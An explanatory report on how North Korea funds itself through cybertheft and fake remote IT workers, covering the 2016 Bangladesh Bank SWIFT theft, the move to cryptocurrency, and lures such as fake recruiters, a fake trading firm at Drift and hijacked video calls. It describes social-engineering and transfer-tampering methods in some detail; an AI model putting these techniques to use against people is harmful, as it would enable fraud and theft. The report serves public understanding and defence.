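# North Korean cybertheft and fake IT workers: how a small state funds itself through deception

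## Who carries out these operations, and why does North Korea need the money?

North Korea, formally the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), earns a substantial part of its foreign currency through online deception. State hackers steal from banks and cryptocurrency companies. Other North Koreans, known as IT workers, take remote technical jobs at foreign firms under false identities and pass much of their pay to the state. Most of the largest thefts began with social engineering, which means getting into a system by deceiving someone who has access to it. The biggest so far took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in October 2026. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies responsibility.

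Most of what outsiders know about the people behind these operations comes from governments hostile to Pyongyang. The fullest public account is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, formed the team in 2024 after Russia vetoed the work of the UN expert panel that used to monitor the sanctions, Newsday reported. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) rates the team's report among the most comprehensive overviews of the subject. But many of the team's footnotes cite only "MSMT Participating State information", which nobody outside those governments can check.

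### Sanctions and the need for foreign currency

The UN Security Council first froze assets linked to North Korea's weapons programmes in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. The sanctions that hit ordinary trade hardest came in 2017. In August the Council banned exports of coal (which the law firm Steptoe describes as North Korea's largest source of external revenue), iron, lead and seafood. In September it added textiles and told countries to stop issuing work permits to North Koreans. In December, *Resolution 2397* extended the export ban to food, machinery, electrical equipment, wood and ships, capped imports of refined petroleum at 500,000 barrels a year, and gave every country 24 months to send its North Korean workers home.

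The United Nations' meeting record for September, *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2017), reports that US ambassador Nikki Haley told the Council that 90 percent of North Korea's exports were now fully banned. Japan's ambassador expected the textile ban alone to cost the country $800 million. Both were promoting a measure their own countries had sponsored, and banning exports didn't guarantee that they would stop. By December the Council was already complaining that North Korea was smuggling coal out by sea.

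Sanctions also restrict North Korea's access to banks. UN members must freeze the assets of listed North Korean bodies and refuse any financial service that could help the weapons programmes, which since 2017 has expressly included clearing payments. The US Treasury also blacklists people and companies, and it can shut a foreign firm out of the American financial system, as it did in October 2025 to Huione Group, a Cambodian company whose payment arm had handled cryptocurrency stolen by North Korea. Because so much world trade is settled in dollars, banks in third countries have good reason to avoid any customer who might expose them to that penalty.

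North Korea still has to import fuel, machine parts and missile components, and because foreign suppliers don't want its won, it needs dollars, yuan or something that converts into them. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team dates the country's turn to cryptocurrency theft to about 2017, when the sanctions of 2016 and 2017 were starting to take effect and the cryptocurrency industry was growing fast with weak security and little regulation. The team estimates that theft brought in about a third of North Korea's foreign currency in 2024, valued at the time of theft. Together with arms sales to Russia, that probably raised earnings above their level before the sanctions. If the estimate is right, the sanctions have changed how North Korea earns its money more than they have reduced the amount.

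### The hacking units

North Korea's main foreign intelligence service, the Reconnaissance General Bureau, commands the country's most capable hackers. One of the governments on the monitoring team believes that Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, probably has a direct line to individual units for important operations. Three units under the Bureau account for most of the activity that outsiders have identified:

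- **The 110 Research Institute** probably has the most hackers, and much of their work is stealing money.
- **The 63 Research Center** mostly spies. Its best-known team, Kimsuky, writes deceptive emails to officials, journalists and foreign policy researchers.
- **Office 970** is home to Andariel, a team that goes after defence, aerospace and nuclear secrets.

The division between North Korean hackers who steal money and those who spy is loose. Andariel's hackers extorted American hospitals by locking their computers, then spent the ransoms on servers that they used to take data from NASA and defence contractors. In December 2024 the team behind the largest cryptocurrency heists broke into the Chinese drone maker DJI to steal its research.

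That team is TraderTraitor, one of four inside the 110 Research Institute. The FBI uses that name for the North Korean activity behind the thefts from Binance and, in February 2025, from the exchange Bybit. TraderTraitor and a sister team, CryptoCore, grew out of a group that the Reconnaissance General Bureau set up in 2016 or 2017 to steal cryptocurrency, after other units had succeeded in robbing banks. A third team, Citrine Sleet, has spread malware through fake trading software. The fourth, Temp.Hermit, has the longest public record: the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and WannaCry, the malware that locked computers in more than 150 countries in 2017.

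These names all come from investigators at security companies and government agencies outside North Korea, who group intrusions that leave similar traces (reused code, rented servers, wallets that turn up twice) and give each group a label. Two companies that study different victims of the same hackers can easily choose different labels, which is why TraderTraitor is also called Jade Sleet and UNC4899. "Lazarus Group" is the most famous of these names and the least precise. People have used it for nearly every North Korean team, including Kimsuky and Andariel, so a headline attributing a theft to Lazarus may mean little more than that North Korea did it. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team uses the name sparingly, and only for the four teams of the 110 Research Institute.

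Attributing a theft to North Korea takes two judgements. The first is that the people who robbed one exchange also robbed an earlier one, which private analysts can often support with code and transaction records. The second is that those people work for the North Korean state. The second judgement usually relies on intelligence or criminal investigations, and the public sees much less of the evidence for it.

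North Korea rejects the second judgement. Two days after the FBI blamed TraderTraitor for the Binance theft, Kim Yo Jong, a senior party official and the leader's sister, called the announcement "a trite provocation". She accused Washington of trying to denigrate her country as a "cyber criminal state" (Xinhua, *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist*, 2026). Pyongyang has mostly denied involvement in earlier attacks too (Kim and Kim, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*, 2026). In the passages of her statement that news agencies carried, she attacked American motives but did not address the evidence.

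### Who runs the IT workers

The IT workers mostly report to other organizations. Various ministries and party offices send out their own teams, usually behind a front company, and several of these ministries and offices build or fund weapons.

| Parent body | Unit or company in charge of workers | Known locations |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions Industry Department, which oversees missile and nuclear work | 313 General Bureau (the most front companies of any unit); 75 Guidance Bureau | China |
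| Ministry of Atomic Energy and Industry | 607 Management Office | China |
| Ministry of National Defense | Bureau 53; Bureau 61 | Russia, China, Laos, Tanzania |
| Office 39, which manages money for the leadership | Kyonghung Information Technology Exchange Company | China |
| Ministry of State Security | Teams that include former staff of the Pyongyang Information Technology Bureau | North Korea, Laos |

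Each parent body keeps part of what its workers earn and spends it on its own business, whether that is weapons, construction or consumer goods. The ministry that manages North Korea's nuclear programme day to day, for example, has its own programmers on foreign payrolls. The work of hackers and IT workers sometimes overlaps. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team describes one hacker who also served as system administrator for hundreds of IT workers, and another who got an IT worker's help choosing cryptocurrency executives to target.

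### How many people, and where they come from

The most common estimate of the size of North Korea's whole cyber force is 8,400 people. The Korea Times' *N. Korea's 8,400-strong hacking group escalates attacks on S. Korea* (2024) attributes the figure to South Korea's Cyber Operations Command, which gave it to a parliamentary audit in October 2024. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, attributes it to South Korea's National Intelligence Service and compares it with 6,800 in 2022. In both cases it is one government's estimate of a secretive enemy's strength, reliable to little more than an order of magnitude. It is also unclear whom the figure covers, since the newspaper describes 8,400 hackers while other accounts include IT workers in the total.

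Estimates of the number of IT workers vary widely. In 2023 the UN panel put the number overseas at 3,000 to 10,000. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team counted 1,000 to 2,000 abroad in early 2025, most of them in China, and another 450 to 1,200 working from inside North Korea, a count it calls conservative. The number abroad probably did fall, since many workers went home during and after the pandemic and more of them can now do the job from Pyongyang. The rest of the gap is guesswork, because the workers hide their identities.

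The state recruits early, picking gifted students from across the country and sending them to a few elite institutions, including Kim Chaek University of Technology and Moranbong University, where by some accounts the specialised course lasts six years. Some then go to Shenyang, in north-eastern China, for further training. Moranbong in particular has long supplied recruits to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, and its graduates often have family connections as well as talent. The job has attractions that are rare in North Korea, such as better pay and internet access.

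### How cryptocurrency is held and moved

A cryptocurrency such as bitcoin or ether exists only as entries in a shared public ledger, the blockchain, which thousands of computers copy and update together. The ledger ties every balance to an address, and every address has a private key, a secret number that authorises spending from it. The holder moves the money by signing an instruction with the key. The computers on the network check that the signature is valid, but they cannot check who made it or whether somebody tricked the owner into signing.

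That is also why a transfer usually can't be reversed. A bank can query a payment, hold it overnight or ask the receiving bank to send it back, but Bitcoin has no bank in the middle. Once the network has accepted a transfer, only the new holder's key can move the money again. If the new holder is a thief, the victim can do little except follow the funds from address to address on the public ledger.

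Most customers leave their cryptocurrency with an exchange, a company that trades it and holds it for them, and the exchange controls all the keys. A wallet is the software or device that stores keys and signs with them. Exchanges keep some money in a hot wallet, whose signing system is connected to the internet, so that they can pay withdrawals quickly. They normally keep most of it in cold wallets, whose keys stay offline. A cold wallet is much harder to rob, but it is exposed when the exchange occasionally has to use it to refill the hot wallet.

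Many companies keep large sums in a multi-signature wallet, which pays out only when several people approve. To move money out of its cold wallet, the Indian exchange WazirX needed three of its own signatures and one from Liminal, an outside firm that helped look after its funds. In July 2024 TraderTraitor stole about $230 million from that wallet. Investigators found no sign that the thieves had broken into the three WazirX devices that approved the transfer. Security researchers suspect that the thieves altered the request so that the signers approved something other than what they intended. Requiring more signatures protects against one careless or corrupt employee, but it helps much less when every signer sees the same false information.

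Stablecoins are a partial exception to the rule that nobody can step in. These tokens are tied to a currency, most often the dollar, and are usually issued by a company. Tether, which issues the most widely used one, USDT, can freeze a balance and does so at the request of law enforcement. An exchange can also freeze stolen money in the accounts it holds. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that can freeze them, so the thieves store most of their haul in bitcoin, in wallets that no company controls. They still need USDT later, because the brokers who turn stolen coins into cash deal in it.

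### Theft and wages

Theft and IT work both fund the North Korean state, but thefts bring in very large sums infrequently, while wages arrive in small amounts every month. The headline figure for a heist is the gross take, or the value of the coins when they were stolen. North Korea can spend only the net take, which is what remains after freezes, recoveries, launderers' fees and other costs. Wages look like ordinary pay because employers send them willingly. To keep their jobs, workers rely on facilitators outside North Korea who supply identities, addresses, devices or payment accounts, and who in some cases keep employers' laptops running in their homes.

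The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimates that in 2024 North Korea stole at least $1.19 billion and its IT workers earned $350 million to $800 million. The team also attributes nine of that year's cryptocurrency thefts to IT workers, but these totaled about $23 million, or 2 percent of the amount stolen.

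## How did the bank thefts work, and why did most of the money stay out of reach?

North Korea's hackers robbed banks before they robbed cryptocurrency exchanges. They sent payment orders from the banks' own computers. The best-documented case is the February 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. The hackers ordered transfers totaling $951 million. About $81 million reached the Philippines, and most of that is still missing.

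Banks order payments through SWIFT, a messaging network that more than 11,000 institutions use. A SWIFT message is only a request for another bank to pay money out of an account it holds for the sender. Bangladesh Bank kept dollar reserves, usually more than $1 billion, at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed). Anyone who could send SWIFT messages as Bangladesh Bank could therefore ask the New York Fed to pay those dollars to somebody else.

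### A year of preparation

In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Nathan Shields (2018) traces the break-in at Bangladesh Bank to a fake job application. On 29 January 2015 the hackers emailed sixteen addresses at the bank, posing as a job applicant and linking to what looked like a résumé. They sent more such emails in February. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file, and by March the hackers had installed a backdoor, a program that let them get back into the network.

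The hackers did not reach the SWIFT system until late January 2016. Reuters reporters Das and Spicer, who investigated the theft that year, found that the hackers had a SWIFT operator's login details and made several short test visits before it. Weak security probably helped them. A police forensics official said the bank had no firewall and had linked its SWIFT computers with second-hand $10 switches.

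The hackers were also careless at times. During one login attempt, they entered the name of a South American currency exchange, which had no account on Bangladesh Bank's system. They were attacking that exchange at the same time, and Shields concludes that they had mixed up the two victims. The mistake helped the FBI show that the same people were behind both intrusions.

It is unclear whether anyone inside the bank helped. SWIFT executives raised the possibility with the bank's governor soon after the theft, and a Bangladeshi government panel said in May 2016, without giving details, that it suspected some insider involvement. Shields's account of the break-in doesn't rule out an accomplice but doesn't require one, since a few employees opening a job application would have been enough to let the hackers in.

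The thieves also needed somewhere to send the money. In May 2015, nine months before the theft, someone opened five US dollar accounts in the names of people who didn't exist at a Manila-area branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), a large Philippine bank. Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), a lawsuit against RCBC, casinos and others, alleges that each account was opened with $500, a fake driving licence and the same claimed monthly salary. It also alleges that the branch did nothing when RCBC's welcome letters to four of the five customers came back undelivered. RCBC has called the lawsuit baseless and sued for defamation, but Shields independently confirms that the accounts which received the money dated from May 2015 and were in the names of fictitious people.

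### Thirty-five payment orders

The hackers began on the evening of Thursday, 4 February 2016, after most of Bangladesh Bank's staff had gone home. The weekend is Friday and Saturday in Bangladesh but Saturday and Sunday in New York, and RCBC would also be closed on Monday for Chinese New Year. Tuesday was the next day that all three banks would be open.

The orders reached the New York Fed on Thursday morning, New York time. Nearly all of them lacked the name of an intermediary bank, which the Fed needed because RCBC had no account there. The Fed rejected them. The hackers added the missing names and sent the orders again. Counts differ slightly. Das and Spicer report 35 orders sent and 35 resent, while Bangladesh Bank counts 36 at first, one of them complete, and 34 resent. Either way, the Fed ended up with 35 usable orders. It paid five, for a total of $101 million. Four went to the RCBC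 accounts and one, for $20 million, to Sri Lanka.

The orders should have looked strange to the Fed. Over the previous eight months, Bangladesh Bank had sent it 285 payment instructions, fewer than two per working day, and none had paid an individual. The hackers sent dozens in a few hours, most of them to pay individuals. The orders passed the authentication check because they came from the bank's real SWIFT system with valid credentials. Once the hackers had fixed the format, the first few went through automatically. The Fed checked for unusual patterns, but usually not until the next day.

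By Thursday evening Fed staff were worried enough about 12 of the orders to query Bangladesh Bank over SWIFT. The hackers had disabled the printer for the bank's SWIFT messages, and on Friday the official on duty in Dhaka took this for an ordinary fault. Staff printed the messages on Saturday afternoon and discovered the theft. They emailed, phoned and faxed New York, using contact details that the Fed monitored only on weekdays. The Fed might have exposed the fraud on Thursday night if it had reached somebody by telephone instead of sending its query through a system that the thieves controlled.

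### What stopped the other thirty orders

A spelling mistake stopped only one of the payments, although a popular version of the story credits it with saving most of the money. The $20 million order named a "Shalika Fundation", and the New York Fed had already made the payment. Pan Asia Bank in Sri Lanka noticed the misspelling and the unusual size of the transfer, and sent the money back.

The New York Fed has said that it held the other 30 orders for a sanctions review and only afterwards judged them potentially fraudulent, as Bentley (2016) reported in *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million*. According to Das and Spicer, the likely trigger was the word "Jupiter". The RCBC branch was on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. Neither the tanker nor the company had anything to do with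 the theft. One person familiar with the Fed's handling of it called the outcome a "total fluke".

This explanation doesn't account for why the Fed paid the four orders to RCBC, which also contained the word Jupiter. Those orders probably got through because they were paid before anyone checked them. According to Bangladesh Bank's chronology, the four payments went out between 12:26 and 1:02 p.m. in New York, and the hackers kept resending orders until about 2 p.m. Fed staff began flagging orders only after the five payments had gone out. Bangladeshi officials complained that the Fed never gave them its own explanation.

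### How the money left the Philippines' banks

The $81 million arrived at RCBC on Friday, 5 February. Bangladesh Bank alleges that the branch moved $22.7 million of it that afternoon into an account that was 13 minutes old. Early that evening, staff elsewhere in RCBC noticed the sudden deposits and had the accounts put on hold, but a senior executive ordered the hold lifted about 45 minutes later.

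Bangladesh Bank sent its first requests to stop the payments on Monday, when RCBC was closed. RCBC's staff saw them at 9:11 on Tuesday morning. Between 10:24 and 11:37, the branch moved another $58.2 million out of the accounts. RCBC froze the accounts at about 3:30 that afternoon, when they held roughly $68,000. If Friday's hold had stayed in place, 72 percent of the $81 million would still have been there when the bank reopened.

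A remittance company called Philrem changed much of the money into pesos, and it then went to casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not yet cover. Philstar's *Bangladesh renews bid to recover $81 million lost in money laundering* (2020) names the Solaire, a large casino resort in Manila, and the Eastern Hawaii casino, which received $20 million. According to a summary of the lawsuit by the casino's law firm, Milbank (2020), gamblers at the Solaire allegedly bought chips with stolen money until the casino stopped them on 10 March. Money is very hard to trace once it has passed through cash, chips and other people's winnings.

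Bangladesh has recovered about $15 million of the $81 million, mostly from a man who organised gambling trips for wealthy players. The table shows what happened to the money, from the original orders to the amount still missing.

| Stage | Amount | Share of the $951 million | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers send 35 usable orders | $951 million | 100% | |
| New York Fed pays five | $101 million | 10.6% | 10.6% |
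| Four payments reach the Philippines | $81 million | 8.5% | 80% |
| Still missing after recoveries | $66 million | 6.9% | 81% |

The New York Fed and Pan Asia Bank together kept $870 million, or 91 percent of the total, from the thieves. North Korea gained less than the remaining $66 million, because the people who laundered it will have taken a share of unknown size.

A Philippine court convicted the RCBC branch manager, Maia Santos Deguito, of money laundering in 2019, and the country's central bank fined RCBC one billion pesos, then about $53 million. The US judge Lorna Schofield (2020) dismissed Bangladesh's federal racketeering claim, so Bangladesh took the case to New York's state courts, which in 2024 allowed part of it to go ahead. Police in Dhaka still haven't filed their report on the theft. By November 2026 the deadline had been extended a hundred times, according to the Bangladeshi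 news site bdnews24 (2026).

### The other bank thefts

The 2018 complaint charged one man, Park Jin Hyok, a programmer at a North Korean front company. Shields links him to the theft through email accounts and devices that the hackers had also used against Sony Pictures. Some of these accounts and devices connected from North Korean internet addresses. In February 2021, prosecutors unsealed wider charges that added two more men, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il, and described all three as members of the Reconnaissance General Bureau. No trial has tested these charges.

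The bank thefts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) followed much the same method as the one in Bangladesh. The hackers got into a bank's network, found its SWIFT system and sent false orders.

| Date | Bank | Amount transferred | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | A bank in Vietnam | €2 million | Slovenia, Bulgaria |
| February 2016 | Bangladesh Bank | $101 million | Philippines, Sri Lanka |
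| July 2016 | A bank in Africa | $104.1 million | Taiwan, Thailand, Cambodia |
| October 2017 | Far Eastern International Bank, Taiwan | $60.1 million | Sri Lanka, Cambodia, United States |
| January 2018 | Bancomext, Mexico | $110 million | South Korea |
| February 2019 | A bank in Malta | $6.4 million and €7.1 million | Hong Kong, United Kingdom, United States, Czech Republic |

These transfers add up to roughly $390 million, a little under a third of the $1.2 billion or more that the hackers tried to take from banks in those years. The total is a poor measure of how much North Korea kept. Bangladesh's $101 million includes $20 million that was quickly returned from Sri Lanka, and prosecutors report no recoveries by the other banks. Shields also mentions other banks that caught the hackers before any money moved or eventually got the transfers reversed.

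The hackers also stole cash through ATM cash-outs. They broke into the computers that a bank used to approve withdrawals and made them accept false requests, while accomplices collected the cash from the machines. BankIslami, a Pakistani bank, lost $6.1 million this way on 27 October 2018. Once the accomplices have the cash, no other bank can return the payment, but the method needs many people and brings in much less than a large SWIFT theft.

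North Korea hired some of that help from ordinary criminals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyberattacks* (2021) describes Ghaleb Alaumary, a Canadian-American who organised teams in the United States and Canada to launder millions of dollars from the cash-outs. He also worked on laundering the proceeds of the Maltese theft, and he agreed to plead guilty. Helpers like him take a share of the money, and the police can arrest them.

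### From banks to cryptocurrency

The hackers moved to cryptocurrency gradually. In December 2017 they took about $75 million in cryptocurrency from a Slovenian company, almost as much as had reached Manila. A month later they were robbing Bancomext. They stole $24.9 million from an Indonesian exchange in September 2018 and were still sending false SWIFT orders in February 2019. By then they had also begun writing fake cryptocurrency trading programs and advertising them to employees of exchanges. The U.S. Department of Justice says they targeted hundreds of cryptocurrency companies in all.

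The charges don't give a reason for the change, but the Bangladesh theft suggests one. The dollars had to pass through the New York Fed, its intermediary banks and RCBC to get from New York to Manila, and any of these could have stopped the payment. The hackers also had to prepare bank accounts nine months ahead and wait for a weekend that ran into a public holiday. A thief who controls an exchange's private keys needs neither the banks nor the preparation, and the transfer settles within minutes at any hour.

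Cryptocurrency thefts could also be much quicker to carry out. The hackers emailed an employee of the Slovenian company on 4 December 2017 and had the money on 15 December. At Bangladesh Bank, more than a year passed between the email and the theft. Two cases can't show that this speed was typical, but they do show that a small company with valuable keys on its network could be robbed within two weeks of receiving an email.

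Banks were also becoming harder to rob. After 2016, SWIFT started a security programme for its members, the New York Fed opened a 24-hour emergency line for the central banks that hold accounts with it, and the Philippines extended its money-laundering law to casinos. That made poorly defended cryptocurrency companies more attractive by comparison. These causes all favoured a shift from banks to cryptocurrency, but the evidence doesn't show how much each one contributed.

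Thieves who steal cryptocurrency have to deal with intermediaries when they try to spend it, whereas in a bank theft they had to get past intermediaries before they had the money. In August 2020 the hackers stole $11.8 million in cryptocurrency from a financial company in New York, and the FBI later seized about $1.9 million of it, or 16 percent, at two exchanges.

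## How do the thieves persuade someone to let them in?

The thieves usually ask the victim to do something that could be part of any working day, such as opening a job offer, trying a business partner's app or fixing the sound on a video call. Malware comes with the document, app or fix. In the best-documented cases since 2022, the thieves posed as recruiters, business partners or friends.

### A recruiter

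The Ronin theft of March 2022, then the largest in cryptocurrency, began with a fake job offer. Ronin is a blockchain built for the video game Axie Infinity. Players moved money on and off it through a bridge, which holds coins on one blockchain and issues matching tokens on another. Withdrawals from the bridge needed approval from any five of nine computers called validators.

According to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* (2026), a supposed recruiter on LinkedIn approached engineers at Sky Mavis, the company that makes the game. One senior engineer replied, went through several interviews and received an offer. The engineer then downloaded a PDF that set out the pay and contained spyware. Breaking into Sky Mavis gave the thieves four of the five validators they needed. They got the fifth through an old permission that had never been revoked. On 23 March they took about $624 million, and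 nobody noticed for six days.

The FBI said in December 2024 that thieves had stolen from DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange, by deceiving an employee of Ginco, which made the exchange's wallet software. In late March 2024 a fake recruiter on LinkedIn sent the employee a programming test that contained malware. By the middle of May the thieves could pose as the employee on Ginco's communications system. At the end of May they probably used that access to alter a genuine transfer request from DMM, which lost about $305 million.

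Programmers expect coding tests when they apply for jobs, and taking one often means running a stranger's code. Someone quietly looking for a new job also has a reason not to show the test to colleagues, who might notice something wrong with it.

Another team has used the same lure as TraderTraitor, which the FBI blames for both thefts. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in late 2024 Citrine Sleet used a fake recruitment scheme to send malicious code to a European financial technology company. The hackers then moved into the company's cloud systems and diverted its cryptocurrency.

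Fake recruiters are still at work. SentinelOne's *Don't Call Us, We'll Call Your APIs* (September 2026) reported finding TraderTraitor's malware on the computer of an engineer at an IT services company with no connection to cryptocurrency. The hackers may now be targeting some people because of the systems those people can access, whether or not their employer holds cryptocurrency.

### A business partner

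Drift is a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. It held customers' money in shared pools, and a group of key holders called the Security Council could change the platform's rules. On 1 April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from the pools. Their accomplices had spent the previous six months getting to know the people who build and run Drift, whom the company calls contributors.

A few days after the theft, Drift (2026) said the first contact took place at an industry conference in autumn 2025. A group of people introduced themselves as a trading firm that wanted to do business on the platform. They understood the technology, and their professional backgrounds could be verified. After the first meeting, they and Drift's contributors set up a Telegram group and spent months discussing trading strategies there.

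In December and January the supposed firm opened an investment vault on Drift, filled in the form describing its strategy and deposited more than $1 million. Its representatives kept meeting contributors at conferences in several countries. Throughout, they shared links to tools and apps they said they were building, as real trading firms do.

Drift's preliminary finding was that two contributors may have let the thieves in. One copied a folder of code that the firm had supplied for its vault, and the other downloaded a test version of what the firm called its wallet app. The group deleted its Telegram messages just as the theft began, which helped investigators identify it as the likely source.

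The thieves needed approval from two of the five members of Drift's Security Council. Solana lets people sign a transaction now and submit it later, and Drift said the thieves used this feature to collect the approvals in advance. The Block's *Drift says $280M exploit tied to 'sophisticated' admin takeover* gives social engineering as a likely explanation for the approvals. Once the thieves had the council's powers, they made the platform accept a nearly worthless token of their own as collateral and borrowed real coins against it. The withdrawals took about 12 minutes.

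The people who met the contributors were not North Korean. The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’* (2026) quotes Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX. Barnhart said people close to the investigation think two of the three front men didn't know what they were part of, and the third probably infected Drift on purpose. Barnhart's evidence against the third man is that he wiped his Telegram accounts afterwards, which is suggestive, but he might also have done that because he had been tricked and was frightened.

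Investigators have also changed their minds about which North Korean team was responsible. Drift at first linked the theft to Citrine Sleet with "medium-high confidence", partly because money used to prepare it came from an earlier theft that investigators had blamed on that team. In June, Drift (2026) announced that the security company Mandiant had attributed the later theft to another group, UNC6862.

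### A friend on a video call

FaceStealer is the FBI's name for a scheme in which hackers impersonate people the target already knows. The FBI attributes it to CryptoCore, TraderTraitor's sister team. The Justice Department (2026) says the hackers have used it to take more than $400 million in cryptocurrency in 18 months.

Each attack starts with an earlier victim's Telegram account, according to the FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026). The hackers take over the account, read the old conversations and message the victim's contacts to suggest a call, perhaps to catch up or to talk about an investment. Shortly before the call, they send a link to a copy of Zoom or Microsoft Teams that they control.

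On the call, the target sees the friend on camera. The video is real footage that the hackers secretly recorded while the friend was waiting for an earlier fake meeting to start. Posing as the friend, the hackers then text the target that the others can't hear and offer a fix, which installs the malware. They often play recordings of several people at once, which pressures the target to stop holding everyone up. They also record the target for use in later calls.

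The fake trading firm needed months to win the trust of Drift's contributors. FaceStealer takes over an existing friendship, so a few messages and one call can be enough. It also gives the hackers new targets, because people who work in cryptocurrency tend to know others who do.

The malware lets the hackers search for wallets on the victim's computer and use the victim's access to an employer's network. In several cases they waited months, or more than a year, for the balance in a wallet to grow before stealing it.

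The hackers have also used the scheme against people who maintain open-source software, the free code that other programmers build into their own products. In 2026 they lured the maintainer of a major JavaScript library into a fake Teams meeting with at least one participant the maintainer recognised. The FBI says the hackers came close to infecting the library, which could have exposed millions of people.

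The FBI has seized more than 900 of the webcam recordings. Some of the people recorded may not have lost money, because recording starts when the target clicks on the link, before the hackers suggest any fix. Dividing $400 million by 900 gives roughly $440,000 per recording. FaceStealer seems to take far less from each person than the Drift operation did, and to make up for it by stealing from many people.

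Greig (2026) reports in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* that the FBI hasn't been able to identify the first victim and doesn't know whether the hackers used FaceStealer against Binance. The hackers have begun adding AI-made faces of well-known people to the calls, but the FBI says they still rely overwhelmingly on real recordings.

### Is deception the decisive step?

The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* says North Korean hackers have rarely broken in through flaws in code, and that their route "has almost always been people". One of the largest thefts of 2026 looked at first like a clear exception.

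KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH, which its customers could move between blockchains over a bridge. Before the bridge released tokens, a verifier run by another company, LayerZero, had to confirm that the matching transaction on the other blockchain was real. On 18 April 2026 the verifier confirmed a transaction that had never happened, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

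The next day, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) explained that the attackers had tampered with the servers the verifier used to read the blockchain. The Defiant reported that these servers gave false data to the verifier and correct data to monitoring systems, so nothing looked wrong. LayerZero also blamed KelpDAO for relying on a single verifier, which it had warned against. It was not yet clear how the attackers had reached the servers.

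A month later, LayerZero's full report, LayerZero (2026), traced the breach to 6 March, when an attacker deceived one of the company's developers. The attacker stole the keys that kept the developer logged in and used them to enter the company's cloud systems. The FBI and the security companies Mandiant and CrowdStrike all blame TraderTraitor. The KelpDAO theft therefore supports the claim that the hackers get in through people, although the person they deceived didn't work for the company that lost the money.

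Early accounts of the Drift theft were misleading in the same way. The day after the theft, Fortune (2026) wrote that social engineering "wasn't exactly the case" and pointed to the transactions signed in advance. A few days later, Drift described the fake trading firm. Investigators can see altered servers and odd transactions almost at once, but they may need weeks to find the employee who opened the wrong file. An early technical explanation is therefore weak evidence that nobody was deceived.

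In October 2026, Bitget, another exchange, accused North Korean hackers of stealing more than $387 million (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). It is unclear how the thieves got in, so the case isn't evidence for or against the claim.

Once inside, the thieves usually needed some other weakness before they could take the money.

| Theft | What the deception gave the thieves | What else they needed |
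|---|---|---|
| Ronin | Four of nine validators | A fifth validator, through an unrevoked permission |
| DMM Bitcoin | An employee's account at a supplier | A genuine transfer request to alter |
| Drift | Probably two of five approvals | No waiting period for rule changes; a price check that a fake token could fool |
| KelpDAO | A developer's login sessions at LayerZero | A bridge that relied on one verifier |
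| FaceStealer | Control of the victim's computer | Often nothing, if the victim's wallet was on it |

Better safeguards might have stopped the four large thefts even after the deception had worked. Drift is the clearest example. It told customers that the thieves had exploited no flaw in its programs, but its approval system had changed on 27 March, five days before the theft. Gizmodo (2026) reports that Drift's own team made the change, which let two of the five key holders alter the rules immediately. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* says the attackers made it. Either way, a delay of even a day before new rules took effect would have given somebody a chance to object. Ariel Givner, a cryptocurrency lawyer, suggested that Drift's lapses might amount to civil negligence.

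Victims also have a reason to emphasize the deception, because a company looks better if a foreign state spent months deceiving its staff than if two signatures could empty its pools. LayerZero had a similar reason to stress KelpDAO's choice of a single verifier. LayerZero's later report is more convincing on this point, because in it the company traces the breach to its own developer.

There is strong evidence that the thieves get in by deceiving people, but deception is a weaker explanation for why they can take so much. That depends on how much money one deceived person has access to, which a company can limit even if it can't stop its staff from being fooled.

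### Patience, and the approaches that fail

In the large thefts, the hackers needed to deceive only a few people, and they took their time. About two months passed between the first message to the Ginco employee and the theft from DMM Bitcoin, and 43 days between the deception at LayerZero and the theft from KelpDAO. The hackers spend much of this time inside the victim's systems, learning how the company approves payments and when its staff work. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* says that in at least five big exchange thefts, investigators first suspected an insider because the thieves knew so much about the company.

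Nobody outside North Korea knows how many approaches fail. People who ignore a recruiter's message seldom report it, and a company that turns away a suspicious business partner may never learn who it was. *Lazarus Group Targets Crypto-Wallets and Financial Data while employing new Tradecrafts* (Di Santo, 2024) describes one failure from November 2024. A supposed company representative on LinkedIn invited a blockchain developer to join a game project and asked the developer to run code as a skills test. The developer grew suspicious, looked through the code first and found hidden scripts.

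A few other cases give a partial idea of how often such approaches work. At Bangladesh Bank, the hackers wrote to sixteen addresses in the first round, and at least three computers tried to download the file. At Sky Mavis, the recruiter approached more than one engineer, and one was deceived. The hackers targeted hundreds of cryptocurrency companies, but the US charges unsealed in 2021 describe successful thefts from only a handful. Greig reports that the FBI also knows of several attempts on people who maintain JavaScript and Rust software. These cases come from different years and involve different kinds of attack, so they can't be combined into a failure rate, but they do suggest that most approaches fail and that the hackers can tolerate the failures.

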